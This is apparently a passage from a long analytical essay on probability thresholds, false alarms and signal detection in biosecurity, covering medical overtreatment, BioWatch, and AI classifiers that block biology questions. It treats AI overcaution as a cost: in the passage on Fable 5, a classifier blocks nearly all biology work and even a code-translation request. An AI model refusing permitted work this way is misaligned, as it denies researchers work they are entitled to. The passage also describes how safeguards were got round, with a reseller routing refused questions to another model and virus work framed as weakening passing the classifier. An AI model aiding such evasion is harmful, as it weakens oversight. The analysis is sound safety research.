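The urinary infection case is the clearest example of overestimation accompanied by overtreatment. The patient had no pain or difficulty urinating, and the chance of infection was at most 8.3% even after a positive test, yet 71.1% of respondents would have prescribed antibiotics. The pneumonia case is harder to judge. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% would still have given antibiotics, although the chance of pneumonia was only 10% to 19% according to the evidence. Giving them could be the right decision if the treatment threshold is low enough, even though the respondents' median estimate of 50% was too high.

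These errors can arise without any fear of missing something terrible. Morgan and colleagues also asked about an unnamed disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that never misses it but gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who aren't, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. Respondents weren't told how serious the disease was, so most had simply failed to allow for its rarity.

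Morgan and colleagues suggest a different reason for the high estimates of pneumonia and urinary infection. Doctors often have good reason to give antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely, and this low threshold for treatment may have raised their estimates of how likely the infection was. The survey can't confirm this, because it didn't vary the seriousness of the disease while keeping the evidence the same. Also, about half the respondents were still in specialist training.

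Dawson uses the term "value-induced bias" for cases in which the undesirability of an outcome changes a person's estimate of its likelihood. Levy and Hershey (2008), in *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested a related idea with online volunteers, who imagined having one of two illnesses and read that a treatment had a "small probability" of success. Some put a number on this phrase before learning which illness they had, and others did so afterwards. The two groups' average estimates did not differ for the more serious illness, which the researchers had designed so that most people would want treatment. For the milder illness, the decision was close, and volunteers who already knew their diagnosis tended to justify their preference by giving the treatment a higher chance of success if they wanted it and a lower one if they didn't.

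Another problem is that doctors' estimates vary widely, even for the same case. *Generating pre-test probabilities* surveyed 819 Australian and British doctors, who all read the same case descriptions. About 55% of them came within 20% of the correct figure for heart disease and stroke, but only 6.7% did for a blood clot in a deep vein. Halving every doctor's estimate would have left most of that disagreement in place.

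It is less clear how much overtreatment these errors cause. McIsaac and Butler, in *Does clinical error contribute to unnecessary antibiotic use?*, studied 517 patients with sore throats and found that two thirds of the antibiotics went to people whose throat cultures were negative. Doctors prescribed unnecessarily in 5.1% of cases when their estimate was within 10 percentage points of the true probability, and in 78.3% when it was at least 50 points too high. The association is strong, but a doctor who has already decided to prescribe might give a higher probability to justify it.

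A teaching programme for doctors at a university health service in Pennsylvania provides some evidence for that explanation. The programme greatly reduced the doctors' overestimates of the probability of streptococcal infection (Poses, Cebul and Wigton, 1995, *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*), but the share of sore throat patients to whom they prescribed antibiotics rose from 34.5% to 40%. If the overestimates had been driving their prescriptions, that share should have fallen. At a comparison site in Nebraska, where doctors heard a standard lecture instead, neither estimates nor treatment decisions changed much. The analysis was retrospective and tested the programme at only one site, so it doesn't show that better estimates never change treatment. But it suggests that the Pennsylvania doctors were also acting on something other than the probability, such as what their patients expected.

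Doctors also have much better conditions for learning than people who study bioterrorism. They see many sore throats every winter, and a throat culture soon shows which patients had the infection. Even so, Dawson notes that ethical concerns and costs often keep doctors from doing the definitive test, so they don't find out when they were wrong. Nobody has seen an AI-enabled epidemic. Losses are also easier to compare in medicine, where the same patient usually bears both the side effects and the risk of going untreated, and can say which seems worse. When an AI company blocks biology questions, students and researchers bear the burden but everyone gets the protection, so no single person can weigh one against the other. Pauker and Kassirer's formula still applies, but the doctors' record gives no reason to expect biosecurity experts to be well calibrated without feedback.

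### Smallpox vaccination before an attack

After the attacks of 2001, *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) applied the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Smallpox vaccine occasionally kills recipients, so vaccinating before an attack causes deaths even if no attack comes. The paper modelled deaths from several kinds of release under different policies. If the authorities isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts, the model gave 7 expected deaths from a laboratory release, 300 from an attack on a building and 54,729 from the worst of the airport attacks.

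Vaccinating health workers in advance would have caused about 25 deaths across the country. The researchers calculated that this would save lives overall if the probability was above 22% for a building attack or above 0.2% for the worst airport attack. At the threshold, the expected number of lives saved equals the 25 lost, so the model must have assumed that advance vaccination would save about 25 / 0.22, or 114, lives in a building attack and about 25 / 0.002, or 12,500, in the airport attack. Vaccinating the public as well would have caused 482 deaths and been justified only at a much higher probability of attack.

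Bozzette and colleagues concluded that the analysis favoured vaccinating health workers unless the chance of any attack was very low, and favoured vaccinating the public only if the chance of a national attack or several attacks was high. They didn't need to say how likely an attack was to reach these conclusions. An official who believed the worst airport attack had a 1% chance of happening should have vaccinated health workers, and could have done so without calling the attack likely or even putting the risk at 5%.

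The thresholds of 22% and 0.2% each apply to one kind of attack considered alone. If an official gave the building attack a 12% chance and the airport attack a 0.12% chance, both would be below their thresholds. But vaccination would save an average of about 29 lives, 14 from the first risk and 15 from the second, which is more than the 25 deaths it would cause. Officials evaluating a safeguard against AI-enabled bioterrorism should likewise also count any reduction in the risk of laboratory accidents or attacks without AI.

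The model weighted deaths from the vaccine and deaths from smallpox equally. Some people would think it worse for a government to kill a healthy nurse with a vaccine than to fail to save someone from a terrorist. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such preferences by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight. A weight of two would double the smallpox thresholds to 44% and 0.4%. People who disagree about the weight can use different thresholds and still agree on the probability of an attack.

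The decision is also different for a member of the public. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), an article from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses the example of a one-in-ten risk of an attack with 1,000 initial cases. In a country of 290 million people, roughly the US population at the time, a randomly chosen person would have about a one in three million chance of being among those cases. The 482 vaccine deaths that Bozzette and colleagues expected amount to at least five in three million. Counting only the initial cases, the vaccine would be a greater danger to that person than the attack. A nurse who would treat the first patients has a much higher chance of infection, and so a much lower threshold for accepting the vaccine.

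### Two safeguards for AI

For a public measure, the formula is simpler to use in terms of cost. Suppose a measure costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the risk of an epidemic, which would cause a loss *L*. If the annual probability of the epidemic is *p*, the measure prevents an average loss of *prL* a year. It is worth taking when *prL* is greater than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

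This is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold in another form. The measure does harm *C* if no epidemic was coming and brings a net benefit of *rL* − *C* if one was. Substituting these for *H* and *B* in *H* / (*H* + *B*) gives *C* / (*rL*). Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a medical version in which *r* is the share of bad outcomes that a treatment prevents. *Threshold analysis* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) also extends the original model to treatments that sometimes fail. A less reliable treatment has a smaller benefit, so its threshold is higher.

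Righetti estimates that AI help adds 0.85 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic and about $100 billion to the expected annual loss. Dividing $100 billion by 0.85% gives a loss of about $12 trillion per epidemic.

Suppose a government is considering two safeguards, each of which would halve the risk that AI adds. Screening the customers of companies that sell synthetic DNA would cost $1 billion a year. Restricting the strongest AI models to approved users would cost $100 billion a year, mostly in lost benefits to everyone else. These costs are invented for the example. Halving the risk is a fairly cautious assumption, since the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a combination of safeguards to cut the risk in one AI scenario by about two thirds.

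| Safeguard | Annual cost | Threshold | Average loss prevented at 0.85% | Worth taking at 0.85%? | Apparently worth taking at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | $1 billion | 0.017% | $51 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Model restriction | $100 billion | 1.7% | $51 billion | No | Yes |

If 0.85% is the calibrated probability, DNA screening is worth its cost, and it would be even if the estimate were 50 times too high. The government can therefore adopt screening despite the large uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack. At that probability, model restriction would cost $100 billion to prevent an average loss of $51 billion, so the government should look for something cheaper or more effective.

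If the estimator instead states 3% because a pandemic would be so terrible, the decision on DNA screening stays the same, since the government would have chosen it anyway. But model restriction now appears to prevent an average loss of $180 billion, so the government adopts it and loses $49 billion a year on average. The $12 trillion already includes the deaths, the suffering and the economic damage. Raising the probability about three and a half times because of the same harm has the same effect as telling the government that an epidemic would cost $42 trillion.

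Someone who thinks model restriction is worth its cost might argue that a loss of $12 trillion is too low. Righetti's central figure for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, or about $21 trillion at the same value per death. (The $12 trillion comes from dividing headline results that are the middle values of simulations, and such values don't multiply together exactly.) A $21 trillion loss lowers the threshold for model restriction to just under 1%, slightly above the estimate. With 10 million deaths, the top of Righetti's range, the threshold falls to about 0.24%, and model restriction is clearly worthwhile.

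They could also argue that 0.85% isn't calibrated, because it comes from the middle of two lopsided ranges and the average would be higher. If each annual probability is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high by that factor, Righetti's published ranges imply an average increase of a little over 2 percentage points. With that increase, model restriction would pass even with a loss of $12 trillion. The decision on model restriction is sensitive to both corrections, and the government can check each one.

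The share of risk removed matters too. If DNA screening removed only 5% of the risk, because attackers could easily avoid it, its threshold would rise to 0.17%. If the government adopted screening first and it removed half the risk, only about 0.43% would be left for model restriction to reduce, which would make restriction harder to justify. Righetti notes that $100 billion a year would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company can use a harm threshold like this to decide that it needs to act, but not to decide which safeguards are worthwhile, because the threshold doesn't include their costs or how well they work.

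The probability and the loss must also refer to the same event. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe how ignoring this leads to double counting in medicine. Doctors must decide whether to keep patients who have had a blood clot on drugs that help prevent another but can cause dangerous bleeding. If a doctor defines the disease as having another clot and also counts that clot as the bad outcome, the same event enters both the probability and the loss. The researchers avoid this by treating the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and comparing the chance of another clot with the drug's harm divided by its effectiveness.

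The equivalent mistake in biosecurity would be to multiply the probability of any attempted attack by the loss from a full epidemic. Most attempts would fail, so this would greatly exaggerate the expected loss. Conversely, an analyst who starts with the probability of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people shouldn't reduce the loss to allow for failed attacks, because the definition already excludes them.

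### Why the product isn't enough

For one official making one decision, only the product of probability and loss matters, and tripling *p* has the same effect on *prL* as tripling *L*. An official could replace a probability of 0.85% and a loss of $12 trillion with 2.55% and $4 trillion, and would still choose DNA screening and reject model restriction. Someone who favours erring high could therefore argue that it doesn't matter whether we add the extra caution to the probability or the loss. But the product stays the same only if somebody lowers the loss by the same factor, and people who inflate a probability out of fear don't do that.

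It also works only if no one but that official uses the number. Once an estimator publishes 3%, an insurer, a hospital and a DNA company may all use it, and each faces different losses. The insurer may be liable for only a small part of the damage. To use the figure correctly, it would have to remove the estimator's adjustment for harm to society and then account for its own losses. It can't do this unless it knows how large that adjustment was.

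New evidence makes the difficulty worse. Suppose investigators find something that is ten times as likely to turn up in a year with an epidemic attack as in a year without one. It would raise a probability of 0.85% to about 7.9%, and an inflated 3% to about 24%. The inflated figure was about 3.5 times too high before the discovery and three times too high afterwards, because a probability can't go above 100%. A reader who knew the original factor therefore couldn't correct the new estimate by dividing by it. If the estimator is still afraid and inflates the result by the original factor again, it will exceed 80%.

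The loss can also change while the threat stays the same. If a country stockpiled vaccines and medicines that halved the damage from an epidemic, the threshold for model restriction would double to 3.3%, while the calibrated probability of an epidemic would stay at 0.85%. An estimator who had raised the probability because of the damage would now have to lower it, and readers might conclude that terrorists had become less interested or less capable. Anyone checking the estimator's record later would have to separate the changes based on evidence about attackers from those based on expected damage.

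Inflating probability estimates could improve decisions if officials consistently set their thresholds too high. An official who acts only at 5% when the correct threshold is 1.7% would make the right choice about model restriction if every estimate were about three times too high. But the same official might also demand 5% before approving DNA screening, where the threshold should be 0.017%. Estimates would then need to be about 300 times too high, so no single inflated number could correct both decisions. Changing the estimates also may not change behaviour, since the doctors in Pennsylvania prescribed about as many antibiotics after their estimates had fallen sharply.

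## Setting the alarm: sensitivity and response criterion

Many safeguards against bioterrorism are detectors. An air sampler in a city and a program that screens questions to an AI model both take thousands of readings, nearly all of them harmless, and somebody has to decide how strong a reading must be to set off the alarm. If this threshold is too high, the detector will miss attacks, and if it is too low, responders will spend their time on false alarms. The best threshold depends partly on the losses from each mistake.

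### Two overlapping curves

Engineers developed signal detection theory for radar, and David Green and John Swets set out its use in the study of human perception in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). A detector turns each case into a reading, such as the amount of suspicious DNA on a filter or a score for how dangerous a question looks. Harmless cases produce a spread of readings. Threats also produce a spread, which is higher on average but overlaps with the first. In the simplest version, both are bell curves of the same width, and the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the readings are worthless. If d′ is 4, they hardly overlap. (Doctors, and many of the engineers who test detectors, use "sensitivity" for the hit rate instead.)

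The response criterion is the reading above which the alarm sounds. The hit rate is the share of threats that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Suppose d′ is 2, with the harmless curve centred on 0 and the threat curve on 2. A criterion of 1 gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Raising the criterion to 2 cuts the false-alarm rate to 2.3%, but the hit rate falls to 50%.

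Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from a detector that never sounds to one that always does. A new criterion moves the detector to another point on the same curve. Only greater sensitivity moves it to a higher curve, with more hits for the same number of false alarms. Anyone who knows both rates can work out the sensitivity:

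d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The blood clot test in the earlier example, with rates of 90% and 10%, has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. The hit rate alone isn't enough, because a detector that always sounds catches every threat.

### The best criterion

Suppose that a share *p* of all cases are threats, and that a particular reading is *L* times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless case. *L* is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. After the reading, the odds of a threat are *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*). If a miss causes a loss *M* and a false alarm causes a loss *F*, sounding the alarm has the lower expected loss whenever those odds are above *F* / *M*. The alarm should therefore sound when

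*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*F* / *M*).

The first factor is the odds against a threat before the reading, and the second is the ratio of the losses. The criterion rises when threats are rarer and falls when a miss would be more severe. The rule holds for curves of any shape.

Suppose one case in 10,000 is a threat and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The odds against a threat are 9,999 to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 10, so the alarm should sound when the evidence favours a threat by at least 10 to 1. With a d′ of 2, that means a reading of 2.15 or higher. The table shows the results of this criterion and some others in a million cases, of which 100 are threats. The total loss counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1,000.

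| Evidence required | d′ | Threats caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm switched off | – | 0 | 0 | – | 100,000 |
| 1 to 1 | 2 | 84 | 159,000 | 0.05% | 175,000 |
| 10 to 1 | 2 | 44 | 15,700 | 0.3% | 72,000 |
| 100 to 1 | 2 | 10 | 480 | 2% | 91,000 |
| 10 to 1 | 3 | 77 | 11,700 | 0.7% | 35,000 |

At the best criterion, the detector catches 44% of threats and sounds in 1.6% of harmless cases, and about 0.3% of its alarms are real threats. Catching 40 more threats would avoid a loss of 40,000 but add 143,000 false alarms. Doing much better requires higher sensitivity. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 halves the total loss, catching more threats with fewer false alarms.

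An alarm raises the probability of a real threat from 0.01% to about 0.3%. The threat is still unlikely, but its probability is now above the 0.1% threshold for action that these losses imply. It is therefore right to respond to every alarm, even though roughly 360 will sound for each real threat. Household smoke detectors are set to be sensitive enough to react to burnt toast for much the same reason.

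The second row of the table shows the effect of inflating the probability. If a designer who fears missing an attack enters one threat in 1,000 cases instead of one in 10,000, the formula requires evidence of only 1 to 1. The total loss then rises to 175,000, which is more than the loss with the alarm switched off.

The example assumes that the designer knows both curves. When threats are rare, the criterion has to be far out in the tail of the harmless curve, among unusual readings that the designer may never have seen in testing.

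### BioWatch

The United States has run such an alarm since 2003. BioWatch, a programme of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), samples the air in more than 30 metropolitan areas for a few dangerous bacteria and viruses. *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes about 600 collectors that draw air through filters. Staff take the filters to public health laboratories, which test them with PCR, a method of copying chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. If the first test is positive, the laboratory runs several more that look for other parts of the same organism's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and a local committee decides how to respond.

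Laboratories declared 149 such results from 2003 to 2014, and none came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease people can catch from animals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015), DHS officials had denied that these were false positives, since the system had detected something real in the air. In signal detection theory, whether a result is a false alarm depends on what the alarm is meant to detect, so a test that correctly finds a bacterium can still give a false alarm about an attack.

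BioWatch's run of 149 false alarms doesn't show that its criterion was too loose. The detector in the example, which has the best possible criterion for its losses, would produce 149 false alarms before its first true alarm about two times in three. BioWatch's false-alarm rate wasn't high either. If 600 collectors each produced one sample a day for ten years, the laboratories tested over two million samples, and about one in 15,000 led to a false alarm.

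DHS made two kinds of change to reduce the number. In August 2011 it changed the criterion by adopting a stricter cutoff for how many rounds of copying a laboratory may use before it calls a sample negative. Fewer rounds mean fewer false positives, but also a greater chance of missing a small amount of the real organism. Over the next 16 months, to increase sensitivity, DHS also introduced new tests that look for different stretches of DNA, including some designed to tell the harmful *Francisella* bacteria from their harmless relatives. No cutoff could have made that distinction, because a filter with a lot of the harmless relative could give a stronger reading on the old tests than a filter with a trace of the harmful one. A cutoff strict enough to exclude the first would also have excluded the second.

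There were no further positive results through the end of 2014. GAO considered this consistent with better tests, but didn't check how much of the fall the tests explained, and the number of positives had varied widely from year to year before. A detector that had stopped working would also have produced no alarms.

BioWatch's hit rate was unknown. No one can release live anthrax in a city to see whether the collectors find it, so DHS relied on tests in chambers and on harmless substitutes. Officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had not specified how well the equipment had to perform to do so, and none of their computer models fully linked the test results to that goal. After twelve years of operation, DHS had a good idea of the false-alarm rate but almost no information about hits, so nobody could calculate the system's sensitivity.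 GAO advised DHS not to buy upgrades until it had established what the current system could do.

Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to look for the harmless relatives in city air. The designers therefore didn't know the shape of the harmless curve, and they learned part of it only from false alarms. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that this problem has no permanent solution, because bacteria evolve and new relatives keep appearing.

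The loss from a miss is only the part of an attack's harm that an alarm would have prevented. BioWatch takes 12 to 36 hours to produce a result. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that a biodefence commission thinks patients arriving at hospitals would probably reveal an attack sooner. If so, a BioWatch alarm would prevent very little, and the best criterion would be much stricter than the severity of an attack suggests.

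Faster equipment would make each hit more useful, but it would also take more readings. DHS planned a system that would test the air every four to six hours, but cancelled it in 2014. At the same false-alarm rate per test, six tests a day would produce six times as many false alarms as one. GAO's *Biodefense* describes a later replacement plan that would combine several types of sensor with machine learning to spot anomalies. That could raise sensitivity by adding information that a single DNA test lacks. But the technologies were at an early stage, and the commission has since judged the project a failure. BioWatch continues, and DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program*, a 2026 funding notice, offered about $10 million for some 20 awards.

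### Classifiers that block biology questions

AI companies use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how researchers set the criterion for an early version at Anthropic. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attempts to get past the model's safeguards while staying within limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most an extra 0.5% of refusals on a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations.

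A cap on false positives implies a ratio of losses, even if nobody states one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that d′ is 2 and one conversation in 10,000 is a threat. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% then corresponds to requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 23 before blocking a conversation, and the classifier catches 28% of threats. That criterion is best only for a developer who thinks a miss is about 430 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who thinks a miss is a million times as bad should block about 90% of harmless conversations.

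On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That is an average over people who mostly ask about subjects the classifiers don't guard. If one conversation in a hundred concerned the guarded subject and all the extra refusals fell there, the classifiers would block 38% of those conversations, and a specialist could find the model nearly useless.

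A successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) works in two stages, much as BioWatch laboratories do. A check that needs little computing screens everything using the model's internal activity, and a more thorough check examines whatever the first one flags. The first stage can have a loose criterion because its false alarms only add some computing time and don't reach the user. The researchers report that this system resisted attack best of the four they compared, with refusal rates they considered acceptable in the first week of use.

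Anthropic chose a very loose criterion for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, expecting many false positives, because misuse could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Blocked questions went to a less capable model, which reduces the loss from a false alarm. By the formula, this smaller loss justifies a looser criterion than an outright refusal would.

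The burden on researchers was still considerable. Rob Patro maintains a widely used program for measuring gene activity. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) reports that the classifier immediately flagged a request for Fable 5 to plan a translation of the program's code into another programming language. One case can't establish a false-alarm rate. But a code translation offers little help to a terrorist, so the flag suggests that the classifier was reacting more to the biological subject matter than to the danger.

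In August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company attributes this partly to the classifier's improved ability to distinguish benign questions from risky ones, which would mean greater sensitivity. It also narrowed a "safety margin" of very likely benign questions that it had blocked as a precaution, which suggests a stricter criterion for blocking. These two changes would have very different effects on misses. Suppose the old classifier had a d′ of 2, a false-alarm rate of 16% and a hit rate of 84%. Cutting false alarms by 85% through the criterion alone would reduce the hit rate to 51%. Keeping the hit rate at 84% would require a d′ of about 3. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), but did not publish either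 version's hit rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

Professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. For these users, Anthropic is relying on verification programmes that give approved life scientists more permissive safeguards. Checking who someone is adds evidence that isn't in the text of their question. It also sorts users into groups with different proportions of threats, and the formula requires stronger evidence for an alarm in groups where threats are rarer.

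Independent testers could supply the missing figures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an OpenAI model released in November. An early version with its classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of one set of hazardous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them, as every version with full safeguards had done. A perfect score on hazardous requests suggests few misses, but a model that refused everything would get the same score. SecureBio therefore also uses a test that includes benign biology questions, and the two kinds of result together would give a measure of sensitivity.

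### The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) details the five cases that Bettelheim and Owens reported. The company's classifiers worked as intended in two of them. In one, they blocked requests for help with a grant application for work, planned for a military research institute, to make the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In the other, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on the stronger models restricted the work to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical.

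The classifiers largely allowed the other three cases. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it let this work through.

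No criterion can reliably separate the requests in these last cases. A scientist developing a painkiller and one developing a poison could send the same question, in which case the two curves coincide and d′ is close to zero. Changing the criterion would only determine whether both are blocked or both are allowed. Anthropic also concludes that a classifier reading such requests can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, and says it needs information about accounts and institutions as well.

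The first case also shows that a hit may not prevent much. The customer reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, whose operator had built a way to send refused questions to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped to edit the chikungunya group's research papers and reports, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. If another model will answer, an alarm on this one prevents only a small part of the harm, which makes *M* in the formula smaller.

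The cases are much weaker evidence about the probability of an attack. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. All of them were in regions where it doesn't offer its service, so even a researcher with innocent aims would have had to disguise their location. The fifth researcher also told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports. That is harder to explain by the regional restriction, though ordinary secrecy could account for it. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of scientists who believed their work was defensive, so an innocent appearance proves little. But if a weapons programme and ordinary science would look alike, seeing such work should hardly change our estimate of which one it is.

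The five cases don't give a rate either. The company chose them as the most notable it had found, and it can't count the ones it missed. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody knows which of the rest, if any, contributed to a weapon, so they can't be sorted into hits and false alarms. The people involved were working scientists, several with state support, while fears about AI-enabled bioterrorism mostly concern novices. The two toxin cases couldn't have led to an epidemic, because toxins don't spread from person to person.

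News coverage showed how easily a headline can present an alarm as a finding. Bettelheim and Owens wrote of "potential instances" of misuse, but Campbell (2026) covered the same disclosure for the technology site Engadget under the headline *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Someone who read only that headline would think Anthropic had established the scientists' purpose, and might raise their estimate of the probability of an attack much further than the evidence allows.

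### Whether false alarms weaken the response

False alarms do further damage if they make people slower to respond to the next warning. Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and soon learns which were right. About three quarters of those it issued in 2008 were false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. After allowing for other differences between tornadoes, the study found that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The study didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers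 couldn't measure. But the effect persisted when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

They also found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. We would expect this if the service were already near its best criterion, where a small change in either direction brings no benefit. Better equipment did help. After Doppler radar was introduced, the share of tornadoes that came with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths were 45% lower. The national false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that were false, also fell between 1986 and 2004. Detecting more tornadoes while this ratio fell indicates greater sensitivity, since a looser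 criterion would have raised the ratio.

Other studies have found little or no effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported on surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter from tornadoes, and people's beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the actual figure. The tornado deaths deserve more weight because casualty figures, unlike surveys, don't depend on what people remember and report. Still, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that every false alarm reduces trust.

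How far any of this applies to bioterrorism is also uncertain. BioWatch's alarms go to officials who know that a positive result need not mean an attack. With 149 results over 12 years and about 30 areas, a typical committee would have dealt with one every two or three years. That seems too few to tire anyone, although a single serious overreaction could do more damage than many quiet checks. Users of AI models, by contrast, notice every refusal and can respond by leaving. Patro decided that Fable 5 wasn't useful for computer science research, and the platform in Anthropic's first case was already sending blocked questions elsewhere. A developer loses business when honest users leave, and when dishonest users leave it also loses the chance to see what they are doing.

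Designers can include these effects in the loss from a false alarm. If they doubled that loss in the earlier example, the alarm should require evidence of 20 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. It would then sound in 0.6% of harmless cases and catch 31% of threats, while the estimate of one threat in 10,000 cases would stay the same.

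## Deciding how much evidence a finding needs

A scientist who tests an AI model for dangerous biological skills also has to decide how strong the results must be to report as a finding. Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence inductive risk. Since the 1950s they have argued about whether the harm from such errors should affect how much evidence a scientist demands. This debate offers the best philosophical support for counting losses in a probability estimate, though some of the arguments support much less than inflating the estimate.

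### Drugs, belt buckles and polio vaccine

Rudner gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements while doing science, as well as when they choose a topic or decide how to use a result.

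Rudner pointed out that we would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before they set off the first atomic bomb. Statisticians openly choose how much evidence to require when they set a significance level. At the common 5% level, they accept that about one in 20 trials of a treatment with no effect will seem to find one.

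By Rudner's argument, we should want strong evidence before accepting that an AI model gives no useful help to a bioterrorist, just as we should before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We should need less evidence to accept that the model does give useful help, because being wrong would lead only to an unnecessary precaution. Requiring different amounts of evidence doesn't change the probability that the model is dangerous. An evaluator could put that probability at 10% and still refuse to accept that the model is safe.

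When the losses are very unequal, it matters what "accepting" a hypothesis means. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for action is 1%. Suppose a scientist accepts the hypothesis "this model is dangerous" whenever its probability reaches 1%. If accepting it means reporting it as true, such reports could be wrong 99 times in 100. If it means treating the model as dangerous for now, acceptance is a kind of action, and the scientist can recommend it without claiming that the model is dangerous.

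Jeffrey (1956) used this distinction in a reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it probable that the whole batch is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and leave the decisions to the doctor and the vet.

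Jeffrey also considered whether the scientist could adopt the standard of the most demanding user. That would give the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake, such as the vet, who would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. The same objection applies to someone who raises their estimate of the probability of bioterrorism to suit the most cautious reader.

Some people who favour erring high appeal to minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, and showed that, under mild conditions, following it amounts to assuming the probabilities least favourable to you. A commuter who followed it would carry an umbrella every day, even in a desert, as if the chance of rain were always at least 10%. Jeffrey objected that this assumes nature responds to human likes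 and dislikes, though he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes right. His objection still applies to bioterrorism, even though terrorists do want to cause harm. How many terrorists there are and what they can do are questions of evidence, and an estimate of the number of attempts already takes them into account.

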